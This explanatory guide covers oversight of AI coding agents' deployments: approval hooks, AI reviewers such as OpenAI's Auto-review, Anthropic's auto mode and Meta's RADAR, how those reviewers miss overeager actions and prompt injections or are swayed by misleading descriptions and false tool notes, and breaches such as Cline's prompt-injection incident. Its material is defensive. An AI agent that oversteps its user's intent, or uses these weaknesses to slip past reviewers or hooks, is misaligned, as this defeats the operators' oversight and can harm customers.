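Anthropic publishes a worked example of an approval check for Claude Code. The check uses a hook, a script that runs before the agent acts and can allow the action, block it or ask a person. Anthropic also suggests using hooks to stop the agent from editing tests while it fixes a bug, or from editing database migrations without a ticket.

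In the example, an insurer releases a customer portal to development, staging and production. The hook allows every development release. For staging, it prompts the person running the session to confirm, unless the automated pipeline is releasing from main. For production, the agent must supply a ticket number and a version. The script looks up the ticket in the company's change system and blocks the release unless the ticket has approval for that exact version.

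In the example, Claude Code also blocks the release if the script can't start or times out, and the script blocks it if the program that reads the ticket's data fails. Anthropic notes that the gate depends on the agent being unable to write to the records the script reads, a rule that also applies to the executor's checks.

Anthropic lists three limits:

- An engineer can manually set the variable that tells the script which branch is being released. This skips only the staging confirmation, which the same engineer would have answered anyway.
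- The script identifies the environment by the deployment server's name, and whoever adds the server chooses that name. A server called "deploy-dev" could point at production, and the script would allow the release without a ticket. Anthropic therefore advises having the production deployment server check the ticket too.
- The script runs in the environment of the engineer's session. An engineer who changes that environment can change the script's answer, even to allow a production release.

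Engineers can also switch off a hook that is stored in the project's own settings. Anthropic's stricter version puts the hook in settings that administrators control and the script in a folder that only they can write to. The three limits still apply, so the production server still needs its own check. In the web shop, the executor does this check, so it still refuses the release if worker 7 gets around the hook on its own machine.

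The hook's check is looser than the approval record because the script compares the version but not the artifact's digest, and it doesn't mark the ticket as used. Unless the change system closes the ticket after a release, someone could reuse it to redeploy a version that the shop had withdrawn because of a fault.

The hook is still useful as an early check. When it blocks a release, it returns instructions for getting the missing approval, so worker 7 can request that approval before the executor spends time on the deployment.

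## Judging whether a change is safe to ship

The code in request 412 can pass every fixed check and still calculate some discounts wrongly. The reviewer has to catch such errors by reading the code, and the operator needs to know how often the reviewer will judge wrongly.

Most published error rates measure how often a model wrongly allows or blocks a coding agent's command, such as one that deletes a folder. This is a simpler task than reviewing deployments. Meta has published results for a closer task, accepting code changes into a shared codebase. In most cases, the company that built the reviewer also evaluated it or paid someone else to.

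### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second agent answers these requests in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Auto-review's use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

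The main tests used three sets of requests:

| Requests in the test | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|
| Real requests from March 2026 that users inside OpenAI had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | Denied 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | Denied 99.3% |

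An overeager agent tries to help but goes further than its user wanted, as the agent at PocketOS did. The reviewer let through nearly one in ten overeager actions. Its false denial rate was 0.9%, assuming users were right every time they approved something. They probably weren't, so a few of those denials may have been correct.

The 99.3% figure leaves out some kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, it fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The lower figure is still safer to plan with for a payments database, where deletion and tampering are the main worries.

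Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Their human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also isn't meant to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. The tested reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning time. More capable models did better in OpenAI's tests, so a reviewer built on a current model may do better than these figures suggest.

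### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code has a similar feature called auto mode, and its early error rates show what an operator gives up by making a reviewer less strict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version, in which a fast filter blocked anything suspicious and a slower second stage reasoned about whatever the filter had flagged.

| Version of the classifier | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
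|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false denials but more than doubled the misses. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the full classifier's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's saved history. A reviewer could also read "correct the discount" as permission to delete a column, so the executor should decide who may delete what.

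Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes a comparison with people. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. In a test environment, they approved or refused commands that an agent proposed. Partway through each session, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

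The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
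| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, so the two tended to miss the same ones. If a person had checked everything the classifier allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. ("When the deployer is compromised, mistaken or unavailable" covers adding a second model as reviewer.)

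The testers had little reason to be careful, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing could go wrong for them. A database owner who gets two requests a week to delete payment data should do better. The testers also tired quickly, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic doesn't give a false denial rate for this version of the classifier. Without one, 89% is hard to interpret, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

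Anthropic's other evidence for auto mode is weaker:

- In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was less common under auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.
- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and recommended improvements. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on attacks designed to find its weaknesses.
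- Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 prompt injections against Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance.

However, when prompts were deliberately ambiguous, automated permission systems missed some of the escalations in AmPermBench, a benchmark cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

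None of these tests involved approving a deployment. A dangerous command is usually short, and the danger is often visible in its text. Request 412 changes a formula whose effect depends on the rest of the checkout code, so a reviewer will probably make more mistakes on requests like it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Meta's RADAR

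Meta lets some code changes into its shared codebase without a human reviewer. Its developers were each producing 51% more changes than a year earlier, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers couldn't keep up. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the system that approves these changes.

RADAR first decides whether a change is eligible, and the rules depend on who or what wrote it:

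| Source of the change | What RADAR requires |
|---|---|
| A fixed script that makes the same mechanical edit in many places | Someone has approved the script. No model reads the individual changes |
| A script that uses a language model | Each change passes the risk score and the model review |
| A coding agent following a preset prompt, called a runbook | The same two checks, plus a clean record for that runbook: no production incidents in 60 days, few reversals and few human rejections. Each runbook also has a daily limit |
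| A person | The same two checks, plus an eligible job and a team on call for problems |

RADAR refuses some changes whatever their source, including any that touch code subject to US financial-reporting law.

The risk score comes from a machine-learning model trained to predict which changes will cause problems, mainly production incidents. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. The cutoff is the safest 50% for trusted runbooks and the safest 20% for other AI agents.

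A language model then reads the code and sorts each part of the change into predefined categories. Safe categories include removing unused code, adding tests and adding log messages. Warning signs include logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. The model can approve a change only if every part is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If the model finds any warning sign, the change goes to a person. Changes from agents and scripts also wait for a set period before they go in, so that a person can reject them.

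RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the codebase. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble, so its results don't show that the model is fifty times better than human reviewers. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at six times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times the average, a more than 13-fold difference before anyone had reviewed them. RADAR's other rules make the selection even stricter.

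A fair comparison would randomly send eligible changes to either RADAR or a person. Meta didn't do this, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the two groups could explain the results. The published figures have further gaps:

- The rates cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that it didn't put into the codebase.
- Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The paper says this didn't reduce safety but gives no separate incident rates for before and after.
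- One part of Meta effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relied on the language model. Separate results for that group would have been the best evidence about the model itself, but the paper doesn't include them.

RADAR shows that a company can let many carefully selected changes through without human review and have few incidents among them. Request 412 wouldn't qualify because it alters how the business calculates prices, and RADAR's model has to confirm that a change doesn't touch business logic that needs human judgement.

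### False approvals and false denials in a month

Suppose 10 of the web shop's 1,000 monthly requests are harmful, and the reviewer performs as well on deployments as Auto-review did on commands. Each month it would refuse 90.3% of the harmful requests, or about nine, and approve about one. It would also refuse 0.9% of the 990 harmless requests, or about nine more, so about half of its refusals would be wrong.

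The share of refusals that are right depends heavily on how many requests are harmful:

| Harmful requests per 1,000 | Harmful, refused | Harmful, approved | Harmless, refused | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 90.3 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 92% |

In a quiet month with one harmful request, about ten out of eleven refusals are wrong. People who see this will start to override refusals without reading them, even though the reviewer's accuracy hasn't changed.

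Reading the refusals is a good use of a person's time. If 10 of the 1,000 requests in a month are harmful, the reviewer refuses about 18, and half of those are real problems. A person who read all 1,000 requests would find a real problem in only one of every hundred. But reading the refusals won't catch the harmful request that the reviewer approved.

The operator can trade false approvals for false denials, or the reverse. With the error rates of Anthropic's fast filter, the shop would have about 0.7 false approvals and 84 false denials a month. With both stages, it would have 1.7 false approvals and four false denials.

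The right setting depends on what each error costs. If p is the chance that a request is harmful, L the loss from shipping a harmful change and D the cost of wrongly holding up a harmless one, the reviewer should refuse when

p × L > (1 − p) × D

Suppose a wrong refusal costs the shop €100 in delay. If a harmful change to the payments database would cost €50,000, the reviewer should refuse when the chance of harm is above about 0.2%. For a product page where the loss would be €1,000, it should refuse only when the chance is above about 9%. A language model can't estimate probabilities this precisely, but the calculation shows that the two services need very different levels of caution.

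Code review products, by contrast, often put avoiding false alarms ahead of catching every bug. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI trained its code reviewer to raise few false alarms, and accepted that it would miss slightly more bugs, because developers ignore a noisy tool. That makes sense for a tool that leaves comments. A shop that uses the same tool to guard payments should make it stricter, since a missed bug would directly affect customers.

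The operator also needs enough test cases to know the error rates. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong, which is very close to the discount problem. It included only 35 correct patches. Even a reviewer that approved all 35 could still wrongly refuse about 8% of good requests over time, or some 80 a month at the shop. The paper could only establish that the largest model, Opus, changes its verdict on the same patch less than about 16% of the time. If verdicts vary that much, a worker could get a bad request approved by sending it again, which is another reason to limit retries.

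### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer that sees only the changed lines of request 412 can't tell which other parts of the shop use the discount formula. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run the code. The shop's reviewer should be able to do both, so that it can try baskets that the protected tests don't cover. It should run the code in a container with no credentials and no network access, because the code may be malicious.

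OpenAI's reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people. The reviewer and Codex used the same model. The comparison is rough because the test covered only bugs that people had already identified, but it is a reason for caution when AI agents write all the code.

Giving the reviewer more text about a change can make its judgment worse. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same code and varied only the text around it. The researchers changed the stated author from a principal security engineer to a newly hired junior developer, reworded the task, or added an earlier verdict that the code was safe or vulnerable. All eight models were affected. On the researchers' measure, verdicts shifted by an average of 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4%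 for the author.

The added text made the models more or less willing to flag code but no better at telling safe code from vulnerable code. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without finding the flaw. The effect was generally stronger for flaws that can be spotted only by understanding what the code does. Spotting a wrong discount formula requires the same understanding. The shop should therefore use the same neutral instructions for every request and leave out the author's identity and any earlier verdicts.

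Reviewers may also trust other programs too much. Many teams run static analysis, in which a program looks for flaws in code without running it, and pass the results to a model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models notice when those results are wrong. They used pairs of real C and C++ functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. Some of the notes they attached to the functions were true. Others were false assurances, which reported a missing safety check as present, or false alarms, which reported an existing check as missing.

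The researchers compared each false note with a true note about the same part of the code. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances. For four of the seven models they tested later, the drop was between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the fixed functions from 67% to 79%, because an alarm made it look for the check, which it usually found.

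The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, almost the same share as for the false alarms. This means the model was able to detect most of the false assurances but hadn't checked them when it answered.

Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably help. When the model was given false assurances, the best wording raised its accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions but by only 7 on a new set, a gain that could have been chance. Checking the claims in a separate call and showing the model which ones the code contradicted raised accuracy from 54% to 66% on functions it hadn't seen. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

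The evidence is mixed on whether text written by the requester can mislead an AI reviewer. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that carefully crafted descriptions can get known security flaws past AI reviewers. But *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading comments in the code, including claims that a security team had already approved it, had no significant overall effect. Thornton tested eight models on 100 short programs he had written, each with one flaw.

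Thornton's result is reassuring about simple tricks, but he didn't test attackers who adjust their comments after seeing how the reviewer responds. An average can also hide individual failures. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) points out that his data include 28 cases in which a comment led a model to miss a flaw.

Thornton also found that static-analysis warnings worked better than the other defences he tried, and models given them detected 96.9% of the flaws. Liu and Gao found that true notes improved accuracy by only about two points. The difference may come from Thornton's choice of programs, since he had confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in them, so the warnings pointed to the answer.

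The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by withholding unverified claims from the reviewer. When Alexopoulos and colleagues withheld the descriptions, the reviewers again detected the flaws in every affected case. Similarly, Anthropic's auto mode gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. Adding that material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

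For request 412, the shop could divide the material like this:

| Material | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|
| The changed code and the rest of the repository | Everything, with instructions to treat any text in it as data |
| What the manager asked for | The ticket, copied from the ticket system |
| Test results | The protected test job's own report |
| Static-analysis warnings | All of them |
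| Static-analysis assurances, such as "this value is checked" | Only after a separate call has checked them against the code |
| Claims that somebody has reviewed or approved the change | Nothing, because the executor looks up approvals itself |
| Worker 7's explanation | Nothing until the reviewer has reached a verdict |

The reviewer can read the explanation afterwards to see whether it matches the code. If it doesn't, the reviewer should refuse the change even if it had been ready to approve it, but it should never reverse a refusal because of the explanation. If worker 7 has a good answer to an objection, it can change the code or ask a person to look.

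Code comments are harder to withhold. Removing them made some of the weaker models in Thornton's study miss more flaws, because honest comments help explain the code. The shop can leave comments in for the reviewer, but it should watch for ones that control other tools. Some scanners drop a warning if the flagged line has a particular comment, so a worker could use one to suppress warnings. The executor should run its scanners with that feature turned off.

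### Asking people less often

People stop reading requests when they get too many, so sending every request to a person may not make up for a reviewing agent that the team doesn't trust. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention when they are asked less often and about more meaningful decisions.

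*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses two imaginary guards for a coding agent to illustrate the problem. One asks its user for approval five times, and the user reads each request. The other asks hundreds of times, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the user is clicking "approve" automatically and lets a malicious one through. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described much the same habit, especially under time pressure.

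Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough, usually because it showed a command without its effect on the files. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had permitted every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

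*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. The pricing manager therefore checks an example basket instead of the formula.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives to constant yes-or-no prompts, including reviewing plans before an agent starts and flagging actions that can't be undone.

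### Assigning each request to a tier

The executor should assign each request to a tier using fixed rules about which services, files and tables it touches. The worker must not choose the tier, because a hijacked worker would choose the loosest one. The reviewer can move a request to a stricter tier but not to a looser one. A request with several changes gets the strictest tier that any of them requires, and any change the rules don't recognise gets the strictest tier of all.

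Meta's rules for runbooks offer a way to adjust the tiers over time. A type of change could move to a looser tier after 60 days without an incident, provided there were enough changes of that type to judge. One incident would move it back. Daily limits are also worth copying, because without them a hijacked worker could restart the checkout service all day under the automatic rules.

The monthly volumes in this table are assumptions. With 40 requests in the strictest tier, people at the shop would approve about two requests per working day instead of 33 a day. They would also read the reviewer's refusals.

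| Tier | What belongs in it | Examples from the web shop | Who approves it | Requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Actions that a program can fully check and someone can quickly undo | Restarting the checkout service, adding servers up to a set number, or going back to a version that still works with the current database | The executor's fixed rules | 600 |
| Model-reviewed | Code changes that need understanding but would do little damage if wrong | Removing unused code, adding log messages, or changing the layout of a product page | The reviewer, after the fixed checks | 360 |
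| Human-approved | Changes that affect money, delete data, add new outside packages or alter the deployer itself | The new discount formula in request 412, which the pricing manager confirms, and the later deletion of the old voucher column, which the database owner approves | The reviewer and a named person, who must both agree | 40 |

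## When the deployer is compromised, mistaken or unavailable

Requests in every tier go through the same executor, so an intruder who controls it can ignore the tiers. Even when the executor works perfectly, it will ship whatever the reviewer wrongly approves. Nothing ships while the executor is down.

### Three release systems that attackers got into

Attackers broke into SolarWinds' build system and added malicious code to versions of Orion, its network monitoring program, released between March and June 2020. They didn't change the source repository, so nobody could have found the code by reviewing changes there. According to SolarWinds, up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, and the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. The attackers had had access to the company's systems since January 2019 or earlier, nearly two years before the breach became public.

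CircleCI runs build and deployment jobs for other companies, so it stores their credentials. On 22 December 2022, an intruder using an engineer's stolen login session copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. The data was encrypted, but the intruder took encryption keys too. Thirteen days later, CircleCI told all its customers to replace every secret they stored there. Fewer than five customers had reported misuse when it published its account, but CircleCI couldn't see into their systems, so the true number may be higher. Replacing the secrets was a lot of work even for customers who suffered no misuse. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records a repair time of 673 hours, or about four weeks.

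In the third case, the developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, added an AI agent in December 2025 that read each new issue on their GitHub page and could run commands. Anyone can file an issue, so anyone could attempt a prompt injection. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the agent had read-only access to the source code and held no publishing credentials. But it shared a build cache with the nightly release job, which did hold them, so an attacker who controlled the agent could reach the release job through the cache.

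On 17 February 2026, somebody used an exposed npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous release was that it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for, but the same person could have used the token to publish a version that stole passwords. People downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to figures from the security company StepSecurity, reported in The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

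### Separate executors for separate services

Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors was unaffected because it had its own repository and publishing credentials. Separate credentials didn't protect CircleCI's customers in the same way, because CircleCI kept all their keys in stores that one engineer's access could reach, even though each customer's keys opened only that customer's systems.

The web shop could repeat CircleCI's mistake even with perfectly scoped credentials. If it creates one role for each of its ten services but lets a single executor obtain all ten roles, an intruder in that executor can obtain them too. The payments database should have its own executor, running in a separate cloud account, and the trust policy for the payments role should accept only that executor. An intruder in the executor for the product pages then can't touch payments. Ten executors would be a lot for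 a small shop to maintain, but two (one for payments, one for everything else) would give most of the benefit.

### Revoking a credential and checking that it is gone

Cline had nearly seven weeks to prevent the bad release. A researcher reported the problem on 1 January, but the developers didn't act until 9 February, after he published it. They removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing credentials, but they deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

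Aqua Security, which maintains the vulnerability scanner Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March 2026 after a breach of its release automation, but missed some. The attacker published a malicious version of Trivy 18 days later.

If the shop suspects its deployer, someone other than the deployer has to do the following:

1. Disable the deployer's roles at AWS, and block the temporary credentials it has already obtained. Otherwise those may keep working until they expire.
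2. Revoke any stored keys at the service that issued them.
3. Try each old credential on something harmless, such as listing the running services. If it works, the revocation failed. Cline now requires a check of this kind.
4. Compare everything shipped since the earliest possible date of the breach with the approval records. Cline's developers checked about eight weeks of releases on four distribution channels.

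Step 4 needs logs that the intruder couldn't edit and that go back far enough. SolarWinds' *Secure by Design* describes sending a record of every build step to unalterable storage outside the build system. Given how long the attackers were inside SolarWinds, the shop should keep such records for at least two years. It should also know how long revocation takes. CircleCI needed a week to replace its customers' GitHub tokens, even after GitHub raised the limits on how fast it could do so. ("Testing the gate before relying on it" covers revocation drills.)

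Short-lived credentials leave less to revoke, but they don't stop an intruder who controls the process that requests them. The TanStack attackers controlled such a process, so they didn't have to steal an npm token, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). To withstand this kind of attack, production has to require something that a single hijacked process can't supply.

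### Two signatures out of three

Under a k-of-n rule, an action needs signatures from any k of n signing keys. Suppose the shop has three signers: the executor, a second build system that rebuilds the same commit and compares the digests, and a release manager with a hardware key. Production accepts a new version only if two of them have signed the same digest, environment and action. Normally, the executor and the second build system sign. If either is down, the release manager can sign in its place. An intruder who takes over the executor can't ship anything with its signature alone.

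The table assumes that each key has a 2% chance of compromise per year, that each signer is unavailable 1% of the time, and that these events are independent.

| Rule | Yearly chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Share of time when nothing can ship |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.0001% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Requiring both of two keys is the most secure option, but it has twice the downtime of a single key. Requiring any two of three keys is a common choice because it is more secure than a single key and has less downtime.

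These figures hold only if production counts the signatures itself. If the executor counts them and then presents an ordinary token, an intruder who controls the executor can skip the count. Many hosting services check only the token, so the shop may need a small program on the production side that verifies the signatures before a new version starts. The deployer must not be able to replace that program.

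The signers also have to do their own checking. A second build system adds no security if it signs whatever digest the executor sends. SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments with separate credentials and compares the results. Some of its installers differ with every build, so for those it compares the components inside. No single person can access all three environments. If one administrator of the web shop can log in to all three signers, an attacker needs only that administrator's password to control them all.

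Some systems split the key into shares instead. If a machine joins the shares to sign, an intruder on that machine can copy the whole key. Threshold signature schemes avoid this by producing the signature without assembling the key.

A rule that only counts signatures is also too weak for the human-approved tier. Under a two-of-three rule, the executor and the second build system could authorize deleting the voucher column without any human's approval. For such changes, the rule has to require the database owner's signature and one other.

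### A second reviewer built on the same model

No number of signatures will stop a wrong discount formula if every signer thinks it is right. The obvious remedy is a second reviewer, with a rule that both must approve. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same things. If each misses a fraction p of harmful requests, the fraction that both miss is

p² + c p(1 − p)

where c is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same requests. With p at 10%:

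| Correlation (c) | Harmful requests that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At ten harmful requests a month, a single reviewer with this miss rate would approve 12 a year. Adding a second reviewer would cut that to about one if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but only to between six and seven if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. It would also increase false denials, since either reviewer could refuse a harmless request. Two reviewers that each wrongly refuse 0.9% of harmless requests would together refuse up to 1.8%.

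Two copies of one model have the same training, so if one judges a flaw harmless, the other usually will too. Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two sets of multiple-choice results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set and 60% in the other, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed, and a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no known connection, did so on more than 99%. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

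These are agreement rates and can't go into the formula as c. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while c depends on how often both are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a more relevant result, in which all 37 models tested missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Independent errors would almost never produce even one such question, even if every model had missed 70% of the questions. A few of the 160 may have wrong answer keys. The rest were hard for every model, and a subtle pricing error could be too.

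Having several models vote on each request doesn't fix this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A team could try to take advantage of this by letting any one of 15 reviewers block a change, but if each reviewer wrongly denied 0.9% of harmless requests, the panel could refuse about one in eight of them.

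To be useful, a second reviewer has to be good at catching problems as well as different from the first. The tester study in "Judging whether a change is safe to ship" implies a correlation of only about 0.09 between people and the classifier, but the testers missed so much that they added little.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran its reviewers on different models and gave some the worker's full transcript, some only the output and some only the codebase. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin writes that "decorrelated lenses stack", meaning that the benefits of different review perspectives add up, and suspects that they contributed a lot to the quality of the code. Cursor didn't publish a run without these reviewers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

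For the shop, the best second check on a discount formula may be an ordinary program, rather than a model, that runs last month's baskets through the old and new versions and lists every price that changed. If customers with a single voucher appear on the list, the pricing manager will see immediately that something is wrong. If the shop adds a second model, it should choose one from a different company than the first and calculate c by running both reviewers on the same set of known bad requests.

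### Changes to the deployer itself

Wrongly approving a change to its own instructions is a more serious mistake for the reviewer than shipping one bad change, because it may then approve every bad change that follows. Suppose a worker proposes that price corrections of less than 5% no longer need the manager's confirmation, because the manager is busy. The reviewer might well find this reasonable. If it approves the proposal, the next wrong formula ships without anyone looking at an example basket.

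The same applies to the policy, the reviewer's model, the executor's code and the credentials. SolarWinds has a "Golden Rule" under which developers control what they build but "have zero control over how those things are validated and secured". A similar rule should apply to the deployer.

An attack on an npm package in September 2026 shows how quickly an attacker who controls the deployer can control production. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that someone with a maintainer's account edited the package's release workflow so that any push to main would start it. Fourteen minutes later, they edited it again so that it could publish unattended. npm accepted the malicious version, with valid provenance, because it trusted that workflow. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, recommends an alert whenever someone changes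 what starts a release. An alert would have given the maintainers 14 minutes to react. Requiring a second person to approve such edits would have blocked an attacker who had only one account.

| Change | Who approves it | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's instructions or the policy | The owner of the affected service and a second person, neither of whom wrote the change | Rerun the reviewer's test cases |
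| The reviewer's model | The person responsible for the deployer and a second person | Specify an exact version and rerun the test cases |
| The executor's code or the protected tests | Two people, neither of whom wrote the change | Ship it by a separate route |
| Roles, keys and trust policies | A cloud administrator and a second person | Update the inventory of identities |

A change to the reviewer's model is the easiest to overlook because it can happen without a request. If the reviewer's settings name "the latest version", the supplier can replace the model overnight. The new model may well be better, but the shop has no error rates for it.

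The deployer should not deploy its own code, because it could then replace itself with a version that skips the checks. A person should install new versions using a role that can update only the deployer. That role is another way into production, so it belongs in the inventory.

In the human-approved tier, the reviewer and a named person normally both have to agree. Changes to the deployer should be an exception: two people decide, and the reviewer only comments. Otherwise, a faulty or hijacked reviewer could refuse the change that would repair it. A company with a single administrator can delay these changes by a day and notify everyone else, which at least gives somebody a chance to object.

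SLSA's published questions for assessing a build platform work equally well for a deployer. They include how an employee with privileged access could influence a build, roughly how many employees have such access, and whether anyone has tested the plans for recovering from an outage.

### When requests arrive faster than the deployer can review them

A deployer that reviews one request at a time becomes slow well before it reaches its limit. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from sending a request to getting an answer:

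1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Suppose the reviewer can handle ten requests an hour, so a review takes six minutes on average.

| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Requests in the system on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 |

Raising the rate from 8 requests an hour to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples the delay. At 10 an hour, the queue keeps growing.

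With its tiers, the web shop sends the reviewer about 13 requests a day. If they arrive over eight hours, that is fewer than two an hour, and an answer takes about seven minutes. With 57 workers instead of ten, the shop would send 9.5 requests an hour, and a team could add the other 47 workers in an afternoon.

If requests arrive at eight an hour and the deployer can review ten, a four-hour outage leaves 32 requests waiting. New requests keep arriving after the deployer is back, so the backlog shrinks by only two an hour and takes 16 hours to clear.

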